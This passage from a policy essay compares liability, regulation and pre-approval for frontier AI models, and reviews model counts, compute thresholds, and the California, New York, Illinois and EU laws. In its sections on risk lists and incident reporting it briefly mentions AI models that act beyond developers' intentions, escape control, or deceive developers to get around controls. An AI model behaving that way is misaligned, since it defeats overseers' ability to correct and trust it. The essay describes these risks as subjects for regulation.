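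Officials can also penalise conduct before it does any harm. A company with $1bn cannot pay for a $100bn disaster, but it can pay a $1bn fine for releasing a dangerous model without the safeguard. If inspectors caught more than 30% of such releases, the expected fine would exceed the $300m cost of the safeguard. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, pointed out that officials ordinarily check compliance with a regulation whether or not harm occurs, while courts applying a negligence rule examine a firm's care only after harm. Courts therefore examine fewer firms and spend less. That saving can be large when thousands of firms bury drums, but for ten decisions it is at most the cost of ten inspections.

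### Liability and regulation compared

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), Shavell listed four considerations for choosing between damages and safety regulation: whether firms or officials know more about the risk, whether firms can pay for the harm, whether victims are likely to sue, and what each system costs to run. He concluded that societies are broadly sensible in leaving ordinary accidents mainly to liability and directly regulating serious hazards to health and the environment.

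A company releasing a dangerous AI model probably knows more about it than officials do, which favours liability. But the company may be unable to pay for the harm, and victims may struggle to trace the harm to it. These two problems compound each other. If a company has $1bn to lose and only one disaster in four leads to a successful lawsuit, the expected penalty is $250m even when the harm is certain. That is less than the cost of the safeguard, so the company would knowingly release a dangerous model.

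In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell assumed that regulators have a different handicap: they know the average harm firms might do but cannot tell one firm from another, so they must require the same care from all. Suppose there are equal numbers of three kinds of factory, and an accident would do $100m of harm at the first kind, $400m at the second and $2.5bn at the third. A factory's chance of an accident is inversely proportional to its spending on safety, so it is 10% if the factory spends $10m and 5% if it spends $20m. The best spending for the three kinds is $10m, $20m and $50m respectively.

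- If courts made every factory pay in full, liability alone would produce exactly that spending. Safety and accidents together would cost an average of $53.3m per factory.
- If only one accident in four led to payment, factories would spend half as much as they should, and the average cost would rise to $66.7m.
- If a regulator instead required the same spending from every factory, the best requirement would be about $32m, and the average cost would be $63.2m. The first two kinds would spend too much and the third too little.
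- If the regulator required about $16m and factories also faced lawsuits at the one-in-four rate, the average cost would be $62.8m. The third kind would spend $25m because of the lawsuits, so the requirement could be lower for the other two.

Using both regulation and liability is best here, as Shavell found it often is. But if only one accident in 25 led to payment, liability would not push any factory beyond the $32m requirement, so it would add nothing to regulation. Liability weakens in the same way when a disaster does far more harm than the company that caused it could pay for.

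*Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, from the National Academies Press, accepts that firms may be too poor to pay damages but argues that lawsuits are better than regulation for very unlikely events, because regulations take a lot of time and money to write and enforce. That argument is weaker for a few identifiable decisions that could each lead to a disaster than for a long list of possible acts like Kaplow's 100.

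Schwartzstein and Shleifer add that both courts and regulators make mistakes about whether a firm should have taken a precaution. In their model, a firm may create public benefits that it does not profit from, and fear of mistaken lawsuits could lead it to give up the activity. They find that replacing lawsuits with regulation may be efficient when those benefits exceed the harm from a firm that takes too few precautions. Their argument supports regulation but not strict regulation, since the purpose is to keep useful firms in business.

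### When officials review the act

Lawmakers who want to prevent a disaster do not have to write a detailed rule, because officials can review an act before it happens whether or not the law's details were worked out in advance.

| | Officials review the act afterwards | Officials review the act beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Police fine a motorist for driving above 55 mph | An examiner gives a driving licence to anyone who passes a fixed test |
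| Standard | A court decides whether a driver who crashed was going at a reasonable speed | The Comptroller of the Currency decides whether a proposed bank may open |

The last combination, pre-approval under a standard, lets officials judge each case on its facts before any harm occurs. It also works on a company with little to lose, because the company cannot go ahead without permission.

Take the ten models again, with companies that can pay $1bn and a dangerous model that has a 5% chance of doing $100bn of harm. Each model needs its own $50m inquiry. On average, the ten decisions cost:

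| Approach | Harm | Safeguards | Inquiries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with damages after harm | $5bn | none | none | $5bn |
| Rule that every model needs the safeguard | none | $3bn | none | $3bn |
| Pre-approval under a standard | none | $0.3bn | $0.5bn | $0.8bn |

Pre-approval, which some bills would extend to advanced AI models, looks far better than the other options in this table, but the table leaves out delay and assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. Pre-approval saves $220m per model compared with requiring a safeguard on every model, so it loses that advantage if waiting for a decision costs a company more than $220m.

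Mistakes matter more as the harm grows. Pre-approval is cheaper than the blanket rule as long as reviewers wrongly clear fewer than about 47% of dangerous models. If the expected harm were ten times as large, they could wrongly clear only about 4%. Diver argues for flexible formulas where mistakes are costly, and this argument holds when mistakes in both directions are costly. When one kind of mistake is far worse than the other, a blunt rule that always avoids it can be better than a skilled reviewer who occasionally makes it.

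Pre-approval can also come too late for the applicant. Kaplow's point that an applicant gets a definite answer in time holds for someone who has spent little before applying. Suppose a company spends $1bn to train a model and then applies for permission to release it. If reviewers refuse one application in ten, companies lose an average of $100m per model trained. They would pay to know the criteria before training, which is again a reason to settle some of them in advance.

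### Why licensing leans towards standards

Diver expected criteria to be vaguer in licences than in prohibitions, first because they have different audiences. A prohibition is meant to change what people do, so they need to understand it. A licensing criterion mainly helps an official predict how an applicant will behave, so the applicant has less need to understand it.

His second reason was that licensing decisions are often large and complicated, so a simple formula is likely to misjudge them. He was less sure about the costs of running the system. Licensing cases are infrequent, which makes individual review affordable, but an applicant who is turned down may lose years of earnings and so has reason to fight over unclear criteria.

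The bank charters that Diver defended show what applicants can lose from this arrangement. The Comptroller approved 18% of applications in 1965, 66% in 1973, 45% in 1977 and 88% in 1980. Economic conditions and policy both changed over those years. The Comptroller announced a more welcoming policy in 1980, well after the approval rate had begun to rise, so someone who read only the published criteria would have learned about the change late. Diver acknowledged that clearer criteria might attract applicants who were put off by the cost of compiling economic data, but he thought a Comptroller who wanted more applications could get them more easily by saying so publicly.

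His first reason applies less well when the applicant designs the thing under review. A banker can do little about the local economy, but a drug company chooses its trials and an engineer chooses a reactor's cooling system. Both need to know the criteria years before they apply.

### Drugs and reactors

The US Food and Drug Administration approved 50 novel drugs in 2024. The law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug is effective, and the agency weighs the drug's benefits against its risks. It aims to decide on an application for a new active ingredient within ten months of accepting it for review, or six months for priority drugs. The application fee was about $4.3m in fiscal 2025, far less than the hundreds of millions of dollars that clinical trials can cost.

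These decisions are few, large and varied, and the agency makes them under a standard, as Diver would expect. A drug for a fatal cancer may have side effects that would be unacceptable in a headache pill, and it would be hard to write a formula in advance that covered both.

The same agency uses a much more precise test for generic drugs, which copy existing ones, and it approves hundreds of them a year. A manufacturer generally has to show that the body absorbs the copy to nearly the same extent as the original. The whole range of plausible values for the ratio of the copy's absorption to the original's must fall between 80% and 125%. Generic drugs treat all kinds of illness, but each application raises the same question, so one numerical rule covers nearly all of them.

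Makers of new drugs also get some guidance in advance. A company can meet the agency's staff before its large trials, and the agency sometimes agrees in writing to a trial's design. The company then knows what evidence would count before it pays to collect it, and the agency answers the question for one drug without writing a rule for all of them.

Reactor licensing involves even fewer cases and fits Diver's expectation less well. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in February 2012, almost four years after receiving the application. They were the first new reactors it had cleared for construction in more than thirty years. NuScale, which designs small reactors, said it spent more than $500m preparing an application for design approval. The commission's staff began reviewing it in March 2017 and finished their safety evaluation in August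 2020. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months.

The underlying statute sets a broad criterion, "adequate protection" of public health and safety. The commission has added many precise rules, though with so few applications one might expect it to rely on broad criteria. One rule limits the metal tubes around the fuel to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit during a loss of coolant.

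Counting licensing decisions understates how often such a rule applies. The country's more than 90 commercial power reactors all use ordinary water as a coolant. Each has to stay within the limit for decades, and its operators must consider the limit whenever they change the fuel or the emergency cooling system. The rule also covers a danger that could be enormous, and engineers can calculate the temperature before anything goes wrong.

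The precise rules fit new designs less well. Some newer reactors use molten salt, sodium or gas as a coolant, and a limit on the temperature of metal tubes may be of little use for a reactor with a different kind of fuel. In 2019 Congress told the commission to write a licensing framework that would work for any reactor technology by the end of 2027.

The commission can also turn one long review into a rule for later applicants by certifying a reactor design in a regulation. A utility that uses the certified design does not have to prove the design's safety again. The two Vogtle reactors relied on a certified Westinghouse design. Such a rule is worth writing only if utilities build copies of the design. NuScale had already applied for approval of a larger version of its reactor when its certification took effect in February 2023.

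## How many frontier AI decisions there are and how much they differ

The last example used ten invented AI models with invented costs. Most counts of real models are based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, and several laws define which models they cover by training compute. The usual thresholds are 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) and 10²⁶, ten times as many.

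### Companies and models

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) puts the number of such models at four at the end of 2023 and 24 a year later. By mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified 33, from 12 developers. OpenAI had trained eight of them, Google six and Anthropic five.

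Only two of the 33 appeared to pass 10²⁶. xAI's Grok 3 clearly did, at about 4.6 × 10²⁶. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 may not have, since Epoch's notes give a range of 0.5 × 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁶.

All of these are estimates, because few developers publish their training compute. Where Epoch had too little information to calculate a figure, it inferred one from the model's benchmark scores. When Epoch tried this method on models with known compute, it missed by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch also listed 22 models that it believed fell short of 10²⁵, though it could not rule out that they exceeded it.

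Companies are easier to count than decisions. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) put the number of American frontier firms at five to ten in their Carnegie paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code for advanced models assumed that it would apply to 5 to 15 providers worldwide, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. In August 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed a federal law for companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent $100m on training in the past year. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, ARI expects the law to cover "a handful" of developers.

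"A handful" is therefore still roughly right for companies, but it has been wrong for models above 10²⁵ since 2024. Each company also releases far more than one model a year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which relies on Epoch's data, lists 95 notable models for 2025, including 19 from OpenAI, 12 from Google, 11 from Alibaba, 7 from Anthropic and 5 from xAI. Epoch counts a model as notable if, for instance, it advanced the state of the art or gained more than a million monthly users, so not all 95 were among the most capable of their time.

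### Forecasts to the end of 2028

Kumar and Manning forecast the number of models by dividing up the world's computing power. They assumed that the total used for AI would grow about fourfold a year, that 30% to 40% of it would go to training models for release, and that developers would spread that share across large and small models much as they did from 2017 to 2023. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) bases its forecast on spending instead. In its median scenario, spending on the largest computing cluster grows about threefold a year, to $200bn by 2030.

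The table gives the total number of models that each expected to exist by the end of each year. The figures in brackets are Kumar and Manning's 90% intervals.

| End of year | Above 10²⁵, Kumar and Manning | Above 10²⁶, Kumar and Manning | Above 10²⁶, Epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 10 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | about 30 |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 80 |
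| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | not given |

The two medians for 2026 are close, but Epoch's low and high scenarios for that date are 10 and 80. Kumar and Manning tested their method by "forecasting" 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell inside their intervals. This is a weak test because they built the method using data from the same years.

Both forecasts are about a year and a half old, and public data can neither confirm nor refute them. Some evidence suggests slower growth. In its median scenario, Epoch assumed that the number of notable models with known compute would rise by 18% a year, but Stanford HAI found slightly fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024. In September 2026, Epoch still listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, and at that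 rate the largest known run should have reached about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then.

Missing information probably explains much of this. Epoch adds many models to its database months after their release, so its counts for recent years are always too low at first. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing the size, amount of training data or training time of several of their largest models. *My picture of the present in AI*, a page on the forum LessWrong, includes a rough calculation for two 2026 models, Mythos and Spud. A cluster drawing 300 megawatts for three months, at 40% of its top speed, would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. If that guess is right, the two models match Kumar and Manning's median forecast of two models above 10²⁷ by the end of 2026.

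*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the lower threshold, 10²⁵, within months. Kumar and Manning's median of 32 models passing it during 2026 is about the same.

A fixed threshold covers more models every year because computing gets cheaper and companies spend more on it. Kumar and Manning also counted the models each year that were trained with at least a tenth as much computing as the largest training run so far. Their estimate stays at 14 to 16 a year through 2028, with an interval of 6 to 29 for 2026. Fifteen a year is more than the dozen recurrences that Kaplow thought might justify a rule.

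### What counts as one decision

Companies train, internally use, release and upgrade models at very different rates, so the number of frontier decisions depends on which of these choices one counts. Other counts widen the range further. AIAL, an Irish research group, looked for the training data summaries that EU law requires for general-purpose models, a much wider class than frontier models, and found 39, with about 20 still missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). The newsletter LifeArchitect.ai counted a major model announcement about every 18 hours in July 2026.

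| What one counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Companies at the frontier | 5 to 15 |
| New models within a factor of ten of the largest | about 15 a year (forecast) |
| New models above 10²⁵ | about 32 in 2026 (forecast) |
| General-purpose models that need an EU training summary | about 59 by August 2026 |
| Notable releases | 95 in 2025 |
| Major announcements | about 41 in July 2026 |
| Text-generation models of every kind | about 390,000 |
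| Decisions to use a new model internally | unknown |

The last row may matter most. ARI writes that models used inside a company can become dangerously capable before the public gets any of them, so its proposal treats internal use as deployment. Epoch's lists contain only announced models, so they leave out any model that a company trains, uses for its own research and never mentions.

Training runs are hard to count even when a company is open about them. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, and that developers use one model to generate training data for another. They ask whether the law should count that computing, and how it should treat a model that keeps learning after release. Developers used to put about 99% of the computing into one long initial run and the rest into later training, which adjusts and extends what the model can do. By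 2025 observers put the share of later training at 10% to 20%, and many expected it to grow.

A count of initial training runs therefore misses important changes. Epoch counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because the Chinese company DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further. But R1 could work through a problem in long chains of reasoning, which made it far better at mathematics and programming. LifeArchitect.ai mentions an OpenAI report that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had done this kind of further training on another model by itself. If that becomes routine, companies could produce new versions with very little staff time.

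Upgrades can also be so small that none seems to need a decision. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability score, which is 150 for GPT-5. Four OpenAI releases set new records on this score within 19 weeks.

| Model | Released | Score | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 | 153.7–159.7 |
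| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |

Each model's range overlaps the range for the one before it, so at every step someone could have argued that the new model was no more capable than the old. But the first and last ranges do not overlap. The score measures general ability rather than danger, but estimates of danger could follow the same pattern.

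Suppose a law requires a full review of any upgrade that raises the chance of a major accident by more than 1 in 1,000. A company makes 12 upgrades that each raise the chance by 1 in 2,000. None gets a review, although together they raise it by 6 in 1,000. If the threshold instead applied to the total increase since the last version officials reviewed, every third upgrade would get a review. The EU's code partly addresses this by having developers run lighter tests at set points in a model's life. Those points can depend on elapsed time, training compute, the number of users or the computing power a model uses when it answers.

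Small steps also have a benefit, because a company that first gives a model to a thousand testers can learn from them and withdraw it if something goes wrong.

The choice of unit can also reverse a comparison of costs. In the last section's example, a review costs $50m and a safeguard that one model in ten needs costs $300m. If one safeguard would protect a model through all its upgrades, reviewing five versions in full costs an average of $280m per model, including $30m for the safeguard. That is slightly less than the $300m it costs to require the safeguard for every model. With six versions the average rises to $330m, and pre-approval makes sense only if officials review minor upgrades more cheaply than new models.

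### How alike the decisions are

Developers already look for much the same dangers. ARI says that it chose its list with companies' current tests in mind:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons
- cyberattacks
- the automation of AI research
- manipulation, including foreign influence operations
- models that act on their own in ways their developers did not intend

System cards, the testing reports that developers publish with major models, show how similar the resulting decisions can be. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both had to decide whether a new model could substantially help someone with only basic scientific training make a biological weapon. Anthropic could not rule this out for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI had no definite evidence of it for GPT-5. Both companies applied stricter safeguards as a precaution. Their thresholds, though drawn up separately, were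 similar enough that a government could have written one for both.

Their answers still depended on the model. Anthropic released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day as Opus 4, but under the company's ordinary safeguards.

Successive models from one company also have much in common. The EU's code lets a developer reuse the parts of an earlier risk assessment that still apply to a new model. A reviewer looking at GPT-5.4 Pro four weeks after GPT-5.3 Codex might need to examine only what had changed, much as officials reviewing a generic drug do not repeat the original clinical trials.

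But the source of a model's abilities can change between generations. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, performed better the longer it worked on a question. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that o1-mini, a much smaller version, beat many larger frontier models at programming and mathematics. An evaluator who judged models by size, or tested them only on quick answers, would have underestimated both. The EU's code accordingly has developers consider the model, the software around it, and the computing power available to it when it answers.

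People discover some of a model's abilities only after its release. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 19 July the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem from 1939, which he had found with the model's help. Anyone who reviewed the model in early June lacked the evidence that skilled users produced over the next six weeks.

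Two models with identical test results could also reasonably need different decisions if only one of them can be downloaded. Stanford HAI found that in 2025 developers offered 45 of the 95 notable models through an interface on their own or a partner's computers, where they can watch for misuse and add safeguards later. The next most common method was to let anyone download and modify the model, which the developer cannot undo.

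Kaplow treats cases as alike if they call for the same legal treatment. By that test, frontier AI decisions are alike in which dangers to check for, and perhaps in how much danger to accept, but they differ in how to find the danger and what to do about it.

### What it costs to evaluate one model

The last section's $50m inquiry is not based on a published figure. Developers describe their tests at length but seldom say what they spent on them. Officials also have trouble deciding how much testing to ask for. The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) describes an article by Commission staff and others on how to learn something useful about a model's risks without imposing too great a burden, and concedes that the right amount of testing is "not straightforward" to decide.

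The number of staff limits how much attention officials can give each model. The experts behind the EU's code wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. If all 100 only evaluated models, and Kumar and Manning's medians are right, each new model above 10²⁵ would get about three person-years of work in 2026 and about two in 2028. If they looked only at the 15 or so models closest to the largest, each would get nearly seven person-years. ARI expects volume rather than skill to be the government's main difficulty, since there may be more developers, more fine-tuned versions and more points in a model's life to examine.

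There is also little time to review each model. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, after testing and improving it. OpenAI's four releases between December 2025 and April 2026 came four to eight weeks apart. At that pace, a seven-month review of the first model would still be running when the fifth came out.

In the last section's example, the share of dangerous models matters more than the exact cost of an evaluation. If each model needs only one evaluation, pre-approval remains cheaper than requiring the safeguard on every model as long as an evaluation costs less than $270m. With evaluations at $50m, pre-approval is the cheapest of the three approaches if between about 1% and 83% of models are dangerous. If only one model in a thousand were dangerous, evaluating them all would cost ten times the harm it prevented.

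The number of companies is known well enough for such a calculation, and forecasts give the number of large training runs to within a factor of about five. Nobody has a comparable estimate of the share of models that are dangerous. Evaluations may not provide one soon, since Anthropic and OpenAI could not determine whether their own models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, were dangerous, even with full access to them.

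## Rules and standards in current frontier AI law

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have enacted laws on the most capable AI models without waiting for a reliable estimate of how many are dangerous. Congress had not passed such a law by early December 2026. All four laws use a numerical test, which is a rule, to determine which companies or models they cover. They require the covered companies to write a safety plan, follow it and report certain accidents. The laws leave most of the plan's content open, and they differ in who decides it, when, and at whose expense.

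### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, defines precisely which companies it covers. According to the copy in AGORA's database of AI legislation, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training one. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500m of revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties. An engineer and an accountant can determine whether a company will meet these definitions before training begins.

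The act also sets numerical thresholds for catastrophic risk and deadlines for reporting incidents. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in one incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1bn of property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If lives are in imminent danger, they have 24 hours to alert a suitable authority.

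The open part is the "frontier AI framework", which every large frontier developer must publish to describe its approach to ten matters. These include how it decides that a model is dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it manages the risks of using models internally. The act leaves each developer to choose its own tests, pass marks and safeguards, and requires it to comply with them.

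This arrangement fits Kaplow's categories awkwardly. Suppose a company promises to add a particular safeguard to any model that scores above 60% on a named virology test. The promise works as a rule, because the company knows what the law will require before it finishes its next model. But the company's own staff wrote the promise, so the state spends almost nothing on its content and the company's legal advice is cheap. Enforcement should be cheap too, since officials need only establish whether the company did what it promised.

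How much SB 53 achieves depends on what companies promise. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), ARI objected that a company could write that it does "essentially nothing" about a risk because it considers the risk unimportant. A company can also drop a commitment by publishing an updated policy. The act allows 30 days to publish a material change and the reason for it, so a company could raise the level of risk it accepts, release a model the next day and explain the change four weeks later. The company must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the day of release and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but neither provision obliges it to make the model safer.

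The legislature wrote in its statement of intent that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care", but it did not make that a duty. A court would normally judge a developer's care under ordinary negligence law, after somebody has suffered harm.

New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in 2025, was originally more demanding. It set a standard by requiring companies, by ARI's account, to have "reasonable" safety protocols. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She and the legislature had agreed on amendments that bring it close to California's act. The amending bill, on the New York State Senate website, replaces the original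 article with one that repeats California's sentence about due care nearly word for word. New York's law is now more specific about definitions and deadlines, but it still does not settle how safe a model has to be.

The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and differs from California's in a few respects. Companies must report incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline that Pozza, Scott and White, writing for the law firm Wiley, call a marked departure. The act gives oversight to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services and lets officials make rules, so they can add detail without a new statute. According to BillTrack50's summary of the amending bill, large developers pay assessments to cover administrative costs, and the maximum penalties are $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones. The maximum for a first violation is 0.2% of the revenue threshold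 for a "large" company.

Illinois enacted its law, SB 315, in mid-2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as closely mirroring the California and New York laws. Its main addition is a requirement that an independent third party audit large developers. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* recounts that advocates had failed to get this requirement into the other two laws. An auditor can check whether a company kept its promises, but would need a minimum level of safety to judge whether those promises were good enough.

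New York and Illinois avoided most of the cost of drafting by copying California, much as Eric Posner would have predicted. Copying also makes legal advice cheaper, because one opinion on who is covered serves for all three states. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier companies to comply everywhere with the strictest common requirements, as global companies did with European privacy law. Those would be New York's 72-hour reporting deadline and Illinois's audit requirement.

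These laws were also easy to agree on because they ask for what the largest companies already did. The California legislature noted in its findings that the major developers had been publishing such frameworks voluntarily. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international measures up to June 2026, the think tank CSIS reports that the most demanding state bills failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. John Bailey defends that outcome in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws published in October, arguing that lawmakers should begin by making companies disclose their practices, because detailed requirements could not keep pace with AI.

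### The compute threshold

The clearest rule in frontier AI law is the training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains its appeal. Training compute is a single quantity that a company can measure and others can verify, and engineers can estimate it before a training run starts. Legal advice about the threshold costs almost nothing, and neither side in a dispute needs an expert to argue over what a word like "dangerous" means.

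The weakness of a compute threshold is that it uses training compute as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for danger, and either proxy can become less reliable. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. Abilities that took 10²⁶ operations in 2024 would then take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ in 2025, 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2026 and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in 2027. A new model with those abilities would fall outside the state laws after one year and below the European threshold of 10²⁵ after three, though it could help a terrorist just as much.

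The threshold can also cover too many models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that a fixed test could come to cover ordinary development while missing smaller models that gained worrying abilities through more efficient training. Forecasts to 2028 show more models passing any fixed threshold each year, and some of them will be routine products by then.

Drafters tried two ways of fixing the compute threshold in SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The version that the state senate passed that May covered models above the threshold and also any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. That clause tracked danger more closely, but developers would have had to predict their models' performance on benchmarks that the bill did not name. The final version dropped the clause and covered only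 models that passed the compute threshold and also cost more than $100m to train. The cost test guarded against covering too many models. If the price of computing fell by 30% a year, a run that cost $100m in 2024 would cost $49m in 2026, and the same model would no longer be covered.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for most models and a threshold a thousand times lower, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A company could still apply the two thresholds without an expert, and they matched the danger better than a single threshold would have. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

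California's current definition includes the computing used for later training as well as the original run, which addresses one known gap. A company that turns an older model into a much stronger one, as DeepSeek did with R1, must add together the computing from both. The definition does not include the computing a model uses to answer questions, which gave OpenAI's o1 much of its ability.

The other fix is to keep updating the number. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. Under AGORA's text, the department is to prefer definitions that are simple, that companies can apply before training, and that outsiders can check. These qualities are close to what Diver called transparency and accessibility. The definitions must also keep up with the technology, which Diver called congruence, and this aim will sometimes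 conflict with the others. The department can only recommend changes, so the legislature has to pass each one.

An agency can change a numerical threshold faster than a legislature can. *Legal Considerations* suggests that Congress set a basic threshold in statute and let an agency issue and revise a more detailed one. It cautions that American courts have recently become less willing to defer to agencies, which makes their updates easier to challenge.

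California's department has to keep the definition aimed at the frontier, so the threshold should rise as the strongest models grow. A model with 2024-level abilities will then fall outside the law, however dangerous those abilities still are. The legislature foresaw this, and wrote in its findings that models from smaller companies or models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need further legislation.

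### The European duties and the Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act covers more models than the state laws and imposes heavier duties in vaguer terms. Its strictest duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Someone has to decide later how much mitigation is enough and what level of security is adequate.

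The numerical test is also looser. The Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but the provider can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on seven criteria, including its size, benchmark results and number of users, and it can amend the threshold without new legislation. A company slightly below the threshold therefore has less certainty than it would in California, but the Commission can still designate a dangerous model that falls below it.

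These duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. A company with €10bn of turnover could face a €300m fine, about a hundred times the maximum in New York.

To give companies something more definite, the Commission organised a Code of Practice, starting with a meeting on 30 September 2024. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting and issued three drafts before the final text. About 1,000 people from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere took part. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, more than nine months after the first meeting and ten weeks after the deadline in the Act.

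That is a high promulgation cost for a text whose safety chapter was expected by its drafters to apply to 5 to 15 companies. If each participant spent two working weeks on it, the total was about 45 person-years, or three to nine per company. The safety chapter took only part of that time, because participants also worked on the transparency and copyright chapters, which apply to many more providers.

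The Code's safety chapter names four dangers that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also specifies what signatories must send to the Commission's AI Office and when. But each company still defines the level of risk it will accept. The Code is specific mostly about matters on which companies, academics and campaigners could agree, as Diver would have expected of such a large and mixed group.

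Companies do not have to sign the Code. A signatory can rely on it to show that it complies with the Act, while a company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, must show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties. In both cases the AI Office can conclude that a company's safeguards are inadequate, because the Act itself requires mitigation. California's officials have no equivalent power over a company that keeps its promises, even if those promises are weak.

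Reporting duties also depend on definitions. The Institute for Law & AI points out, in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, that the European duty depends on the meaning of "serious incident". The Act defines one by the harm it leads to, such as a death or serious damage to property. California's list of critical safety incidents includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. But the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, counts only if someone dies or is injured as a result.

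| Law | Fixed in advance | Who fills in the rest, and when | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 10²⁶ operations, $500m revenue, 15-day reports | Each developer, in a framework it can revise | Developers for frameworks, the state for oversight |
| New York | Nearly the same tests, 72-hour reports | Each developer, and officials through later regulations | Developers, including the state office's costs |
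| Illinois | Nearly the same tests, independent audits | Each developer | Developers, including audits |
| European Union | Presumption at 10²⁵ operations, procedures in the Code | Drafters in 2024–25, each developer, then the AI Office | Participants in the drafting, developers, the Commission |

### Federal practice in 2026

The US government has been reviewing new models without a statute that defines which ones are acceptable. In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". The order set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

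By August, ARI was describing a less voluntary process, in which the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI called for clear and impartial rules to replace ad hoc intervention. It was arguing for its own federal scheme, and it did not name any model in its blueprint that officials had delayed, so the blueprint does not show how often this happened or how long companies waited.

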